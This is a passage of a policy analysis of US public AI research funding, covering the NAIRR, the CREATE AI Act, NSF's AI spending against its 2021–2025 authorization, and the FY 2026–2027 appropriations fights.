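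Some computing will come through other programs. In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million program of state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, in which universities, governments, companies and philanthropies will expand local access. The operations center will coordinate with these hubs and with two NSF programs on scientific data. The Texas center also leads NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility, and its director, Dan Stanzione, expects that facility to supply computing for NAIRR users' large projects.

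As of late 2026, the NAIRR has an operator with funding into 2031 and a growing number of users. Whether it lasts still depends on NSF's choices and yearly appropriations, though NSF calls it a long-term national capability.

### The CREATE AI Act

The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would turn that choice into a legal duty. It would add a new title to the 2020 Act, under which the NSF Director "shall establish" the NAIRR within a year of enactment. NSF would need a dedicated office to oversee the NAIRR and would have to publish a progress report every year. The office could hold a competition to select an outside organization to run daily operations, as NSF has already done.

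The bill keeps much of the task force's list of users. It bars anyone who works for, or acts on behalf of, certain foreign countries, and requires the NAIRR to follow existing federal rules on research security. It allows fees, as long as there is a free tier "based on available funds and anticipated costs and demand". But it leaves out the interagency steering committee, the ethics board and the independent evaluation, and has no provisions on privacy or civil rights.

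The Senate text does not authorize any money, so NSF could comply with a small NAIRR, perhaps one not much larger than today's. The bill alone would not bring the resource close to the scale the task force planned. It would, however, prevent a future Director from closing the NAIRR, and the yearly report might finally show how demand compares with supply.

The bill has support from both parties. Senator Todd Young, the Indiana Republican who introduced the Senate version on 29 April 2026, presents it as a way to keep ahead of China. His Democratic cosponsor, Cory Booker, said in a statement quoted by FedScoop that it would prevent "a small number of large companies" from shaping AI research alone. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists endorsements from engineers and from the technology industry's trade association.

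On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved the House version by 29 votes to 0, after adding a requirement that the NAIRR's resources work with one another. LegiScan's record of the bill, *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), showed no full House vote by early September. Committee approval is weak evidence that the bill will pass. The same committee advanced an earlier version in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

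### Is a public resource worth building?

One objection to a NAIRR is its cost. Computers age quickly, so the government would take on a permanent expense, when it could instead let researchers buy computing with their existing grants. The task force's plan partly addresses this objection, because small allocations for classes and beginners would reach people without grants. The task force also found that the computing in its cost estimate supported about $6 billion of federally funded research, and some of that money is wasted if researchers cannot run their experiments. This is a good argument for helping universities with few machines, but a weaker one for subsidizing rich laboratories, which would also be eligible.

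Others might object that the NAIRR is too small to matter. Private investment in AI was about $93.5 billion in 2021, more than 200 times the NAIRR's planned yearly budget. Even the trillion-parameter target was modest, since Google had built a 1.6-trillion-parameter model before the task force finished its work. According to Stanford's AI Index, cited in Klosowski's *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (2026), companies produced over 90 percent of the notable models the index tracked for 2025.

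Britain has put more public money into its equivalent. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the country invested £250 million in a first stage centered on two university supercomputers and has pledged more than £1 billion to expand the program. The government has published an outside evaluation of how the facilities were set up and first operated.

A NAIRR does not have to compete with companies at training the largest models. Testing an existing model usually takes far less computing than training it, and much scientific work with AI also needs far less. Klosowski argues that universities and hospitals know which questions matter in their fields and can test whether a model works outside the place where its developers built it. Universities could also lend idle computers to one another if they were compensated for the electricity and staff time.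 The task force suggested a similar exchange. Such arrangements would help with many smaller jobs but would not let an academic team reproduce the training of a leading commercial model.

Academics therefore need companies to give them access for research on the most capable models. ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource* explains that supporters want the NAIRR to spread AI research beyond a few large companies. The most serious objection is that the pilot relies on some of those companies. A company can stop donating, and researchers may find it awkward to publish damaging findings about a company whose computing made their study possible. If the government rents more cloud services, public money will go to firms that already dominate the market.

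The task force wanted at least 18 providers, with no award above $200 million, and a mix of commercial clouds and machines at universities and national laboratories. With commercial clouds, researchers could use new chips without waiting for the government to build a data center. If agencies paid for that mix, no single company could do much harm by leaving. The present NAIRR also has many partners, but much less money to replace one that leaves. Its independence will depend largely on how much time its users get on publicly funded machines, such as those at the Texas center.

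## Authorized funding compared with what NSF spent on AI

Section 5401 authorized $4,796.25 million for NSF over five fiscal years, starting with $868 million in FY 2021 and rising by 5 percent a year. The NSF AI total, the agency's yearly sum of AI spending across its directorates, is the closest thing to a record of how NSF used that authority. For FY 2021, FY 2024 and FY 2025 combined, the AI total was about 79 percent of the amount authorized for those three years.

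| Fiscal year | Authorized ($ million) | NSF AI total ($ million) | Gap ($ million) | AI total as share of authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 868.00 | 701.78 (actual) | 166.22 | 81% |
| 2022 | 911.40 | "TBD" in the FY 2023 request | – | – |
| 2023 | 956.97 | 734.41 (request) | 222.56 | 77% |
| 2024 | 1,004.82 | 635.65 (current plan) | 369.17 | 63% |
| 2025 | 1,055.06 | 965.18 (current plan) | 89.88 | 91% |

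The AI totals for FY 2021 and FY 2023 come from the *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* chapter of NSF's FY 2023 budget request. The FY 2024 total is in the chapter of the same name in the FY 2026 request, and the FY 2025 total is in the FY 2027 request. The FY 2023 figure is only what the President asked for, so it is weak evidence of what NSF spent. The FY 2024 and FY 2025 figures are current plans, which are better evidence because NSF published each one after the fiscal year had ended, but they are not final accounts.

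Between FY 2021 and FY 2024, authorized funding grew by $137 million while NSF's total AI spending fell by $66 million. AI spending in computer science hardly changed. More than half of the decline came from the directorate for mathematics and the physical sciences, where AI spending fell from $110.63 million to $73.07 million.

### Why the comparison is rough

Congress funds NSF through a few broad accounts, the largest of which is for research, and NSF divides most of that money among fields. The appropriations law has no line for the Act, including section 5401.

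The AI total is an imperfect substitute because, as NSF warns, it "may have overlap with other topics and programs". For example, a project that uses machine learning to design a new alloy could count toward both the AI total and the advanced materials total, which NSF lists separately as $578.88 million in FY 2025. Some of the spending NSF counts as AI would therefore have gone to the same projects without any AI law.

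The total also includes work that NSF began before the Act. In its FY 2023 request, NSF listed among its AI investments the Frontera supercomputer, CloudBank (a $5 million service from FY 2019 that helps academics use commercial clouds), and two projects on deep learning theory that it funded with the Simons Foundation in FY 2020. These all serve the aims of section 5401 but did not result from it. The total could also be too low if directorates leave out computing or education grants that help AI researchers but are not mainly about AI.

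NSF publishes a yearly list of the laws that authorize its spending. *National Science Foundation Current Authorizations*, from the FY 2026 request, lists the full $1,004.82 million for FY 2024 and $1,055.06 million for FY 2025 under the pilot of fast-reviewed grants, but the Act authorizes those sums for everything in section 5401. This is probably a clerical error, since nobody proposed to spend a billion dollars a year on the pilot. NSF repeated the entry in the FY 2027 request.

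NSF prints asterisks in the columns where spending should appear. It explains in a note that it "only reports actual amounts" in this list, and the columns cover plans and requests. The list puts a billion dollars under the wrong heading and doesn't show how much of the AI authorization NSF used.

Other agencies have similar problems. The think tank SCSP (2024), which grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, found that the government has no standardized, timely and accurate reporting of what Congress authorizes and appropriates for AI research. Stopgap funding laws make the money harder to track, especially for individual programs.

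### FY 2021 as an example

For FY 2021, the President requested $7,741 million for all of NSF. Congress provided $9,087 million, of which $600 million was pandemic relief. Even without the relief money, NSF received about $745 million more than the President had requested.

The Act became law three months into that fiscal year and authorized $868 million for section 5401. In the explanatory statement for the year's appropriations, Congress allowed NSF to spend up to the authorized amount on AI. The statement set no minimum, so NSF could have spent much less without ignoring Congress.

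NSF spent $701.78 million on AI. Nearly half went through the computer science directorate, while education received $29 million and the social sciences $15 million. To reach the authorized ceiling, NSF would have had to move another $166 million into AI, about 2 percent of its regular appropriation. It had enough money to do this, but it would have had to take the same amount from other fields, and Congress had not specified which ones to cut.

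This "actual" figure includes $86.79 million for the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships, which did not exist in FY 2021. NSF later assigned that spending to the directorate so that readers could compare years.

### The jump in FY 2025

The AI total rose by $330 million, or 52 percent, between the FY 2024 and FY 2025 plans. Congress did not supply new money for the increase, since NSF's research account stayed at $7,176.5 million and its education account at $1,172 million. The agency's overall appropriation fell by $234 million because the President did not release the FY 2025 construction money, which Congress had provided as emergency funding.

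NSF must therefore have moved money from other fields, counted more of its existing work as AI, or both. It could have moved that much, since the $330 million rise is only about 4 percent of its research and education accounts. The AI Institutes cannot explain most of the rise, because the July 2025 round was $100 million, less than a third of it, even if NSF had paid for all five years at once.

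There are also signs that NSF changed how it classifies spending. Its FY 2027 request presents AI as a "Frontier Initiative" that includes "machine learning, autonomy, and related foci", and merges advanced manufacturing and microelectronics into one category. NSF may well have broadened the AI category as part of these changes. A breakdown by directorate would help settle the question, but NSF left it out of this request after including it in earlier ones.

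The FY 2025 share of 91 percent is therefore the least reliable in the comparison. It might have been much lower if NSF had counted AI as it did in FY 2024.

### FY 2026: money without an authorization

The authorization ended with FY 2025, on 30 September 2025, but this evidently did not stop Congress from funding AI research. For FY 2026 the President asked Congress to cut NSF to $3.9 billion, but Congress provided $8.75 billion. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, Congress held the research account level and named AI among the investments that the money should support.

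Congress cut the education account by 20 percent, to $938 million. The cut could affect the Act's education grants, although the education directorate has never accounted for much of NSF's AI spending.

Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service, reports that Congress provided $30 million for the NAIRR pilot and told NSF to "equitably distribute funding" among the basic research directorates and the technology directorate. That instruction makes it harder for NSF to expand AI spending by cutting biology or the geosciences, but "equitably" is vague enough to leave NSF considerable discretion.

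It is unclear how much of the FY 2026 money went to AI. When NSF sent Congress its next budget request in April 2026, halfway through the fiscal year, it still listed its FY 2026 AI total as "TBD".

### The FY 2027 request

The President's request for FY 2027 would reduce NSF's discretionary budget, the part that Congress sets each year, to $3,963 million. That is 55 percent less than in FY 2025. The request also includes a separate $900 million for an Antarctic research ship.

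AI would receive $655.23 million, 32 percent less than in the FY 2025 plan. The administration would cut AI less than other work, so AI's share of the discretionary budget would grow from 11 percent to 17 percent.

The $655.23 million figure is also identical to the AI figure in the FY 2026 request, so NSF probably carried it over. If NSF widened its definition of AI in the meantime, the two years are not comparable and the real cut could be smaller than 32 percent.

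The FY 2026 request shows where that sum was meant to go.

| Part of NSF | FY 2021 actual ($ million) | FY 2024 current plan ($ million) | FY 2026 request ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 344.00 | 342.18 | 284.54 |
| Mathematics and physical sciences | 110.63 | 73.07 | 90.07 |
| Technology and partnerships | 86.79 | 72.23 | 72.23 |
| Engineering | 85.86 | 77.80 | 83.19 |
| Education | 29.04 | 35.00 | 35.00 |
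| Biology | 20.00 | 20.00 | 50.00 |
| Social sciences | 15.06 | 12.42 | 15.00 |
| Geosciences, including polar | 1.00 | 1.95 | 24.20 |
| Other | 9.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Computer science would have lost $58 million compared with FY 2024, while biology and the geosciences would have gained a combined $52 million. That is a shift from research on AI itself toward the use of AI in other sciences. The FY 2027 request continues this shift, with money for automated experiments and very large scientific data sets.

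The FY 2027 split cannot be quite the same, because NSF would close its social science directorate that year and transfer only the grants that fit the administration's priorities. Social scientists study how people use and misjudge AI systems, and Congress designed the technology ethics fellowships partly for social science professors.

The topics NSF lists have also changed. For FY 2023, NSF promised work on fairness, ethics, accountability, transparency, safety and security "across all areas of AI". The research list for FY 2026 has "explainability and robustness", and the one for FY 2027 has "interpretability, control and robustness". The newer wording is closer to the technical problem of keeping capable systems under human control, but NSF gives no dollar amount for any of these topics, so the change in wording is weak evidence of how spending changed.

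### What Congress has done about FY 2027

On 13 May 2026, the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 to approve a bill with $7 billion for NSF. The American Educational Research Association's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026) describes this as a cut of $1.5 billion, or 20 percent, from FY 2026. The percentage is right, but the cut from the FY 2026 level of $8.75 billion is $1.75 billion. The committee sent the bill to the full House two days later (House Appropriations Committee, *H.R. 8845*, 2026). The year before, House appropriators had also proposed a smaller cut to science than the President had, according to *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) from COSSA, an association of social science groups.

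In the *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, the House Appropriations Committee's majority argues that the bill "right-sizes federal agencies" and returns them to their core missions. The bill, which also covers law enforcement and the space program, would reduce total funding by only $670 million from the previous year. NSF would lose more than twice that amount, so combined funding for everything else in the bill would rise.

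Congress has not finished the FY 2027 appropriations. It passed a stopgap law that keeps agencies at their final FY 2026 funding levels through December 11, 2026, according to Harvard's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* continues the funding under the "authority and conditions" of the FY 2026 laws.

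Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that another stopgap funding bill, lasting until February or March, looked likely at the end of November. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a first step toward combining a stopgap with the annual defense policy bill, according to Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*.

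Under either stopgap, NSF would operate at a rate of about $8.75 billion a year, more than twice the request. But a proposed cut can affect grants before Congress votes on it, as former program officer Kevin Johnson said of the 2025 proposal.

### Bills that would renew the authorization

The NSF AI Education Act, H.R. 5351, would renew the authorization from FY 2027, leaving FY 2026 without an authorization. Two other pending bills, S. 3957 and H.R. 8516, would add to NSF's duties or funding. Each bill will lapse unless it passes before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

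A new authorization might not change NSF's funding much. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized very large increases for NSF as a whole, but Congress's appropriations have fallen further short of those levels every year.

| Fiscal year | Authorized for NSF ($ billion) | Appropriated ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.90 | 9.88 | 83% |
| 2024 | 15.65 | 9.06 | 58% |
| 2025 | 16.71 | 8.83 | 53% |
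| 2026 | 17.83 | 8.75 | 49% |

The four-year shortfall is about $25.6 billion. AI seems to have done better than NSF as a whole, but the two comparisons measure different things, because appropriations are fixed sums in law while NSF decides what to count as AI. Supporters of a program can still cite an authorization when they ask appropriators for money, but appropriators have felt free to ignore this one.

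### How much should NSF spend on AI?

The highest of the prominent funding targets came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created in 2018. It wanted the government to spend $32 billion a year on nondefense AI research by 2026, largely to keep ahead of China. NSF's AI total for FY 2025 is 3 percent of that target, which covered all civilian agencies. Even NSF's entire FY 2026 budget is little more than a quarter of it.

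Universities would have needed many more researchers and computers to use so much money so quickly, but they could probably have used more than they received. NSF expected to fund only 19 percent of the competitive proposals it reviewed in FY 2025. That rate covers all fields, and many of the rejected proposals were no doubt weak, but it does not suggest that NSF lacked projects to fund.

The administration starts from a smaller budget. NSF describes a "constrained fiscal environment" in which it must favor the work with the greatest potential, and it puts AI and quantum research first. The House Science Committee (2026) lists American leadership in AI among the priorities of the White House science office under Michael Kratsios. If the total must shrink, there is a reasonable case for sparing AI, which may speed up research in many other fields. NSF adds that basic research keeps AI from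 "being driven solely by near-term market forces". That is a good reason for public funding, but it is hard to reconcile with a request to cut that funding by a third.

Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee object to the size of the cuts and call the House bill an attack on the country's "scientific and economic competitiveness". Their complaint is about science in general, but cuts to other fields could also weaken AI research, because about half of the FY 2021 AI total came from outside computer science. Under the FY 2027 request, the mathematics and physical sciences directorate would lose two-thirds of its budget. The number of graduate students whom NSF supports would fall from about 40,200 to 13,000, and some of the students no longer supported would have gone into AI.

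The budget of NSF's computer science directorate would shrink from $933 million to $346 million. If the directorate still spent $285 million on AI, as in the FY 2026 request, it would have about $60 million left for everything else, including the work on networks, software and theory that AI researchers rely on.

The critics have the better argument about cuts this large. The administration wants AI to speed up discovery across the sciences, but that requires scientists who can produce the data and check the results, and the request would pay for far fewer of them. The conflict would be much milder at the House committee's level of $7 billion. NSF could then fund AI at the last authorized level of $1,055 million with about 15 percent of that budget, a smaller share than AI would get under the President's request.
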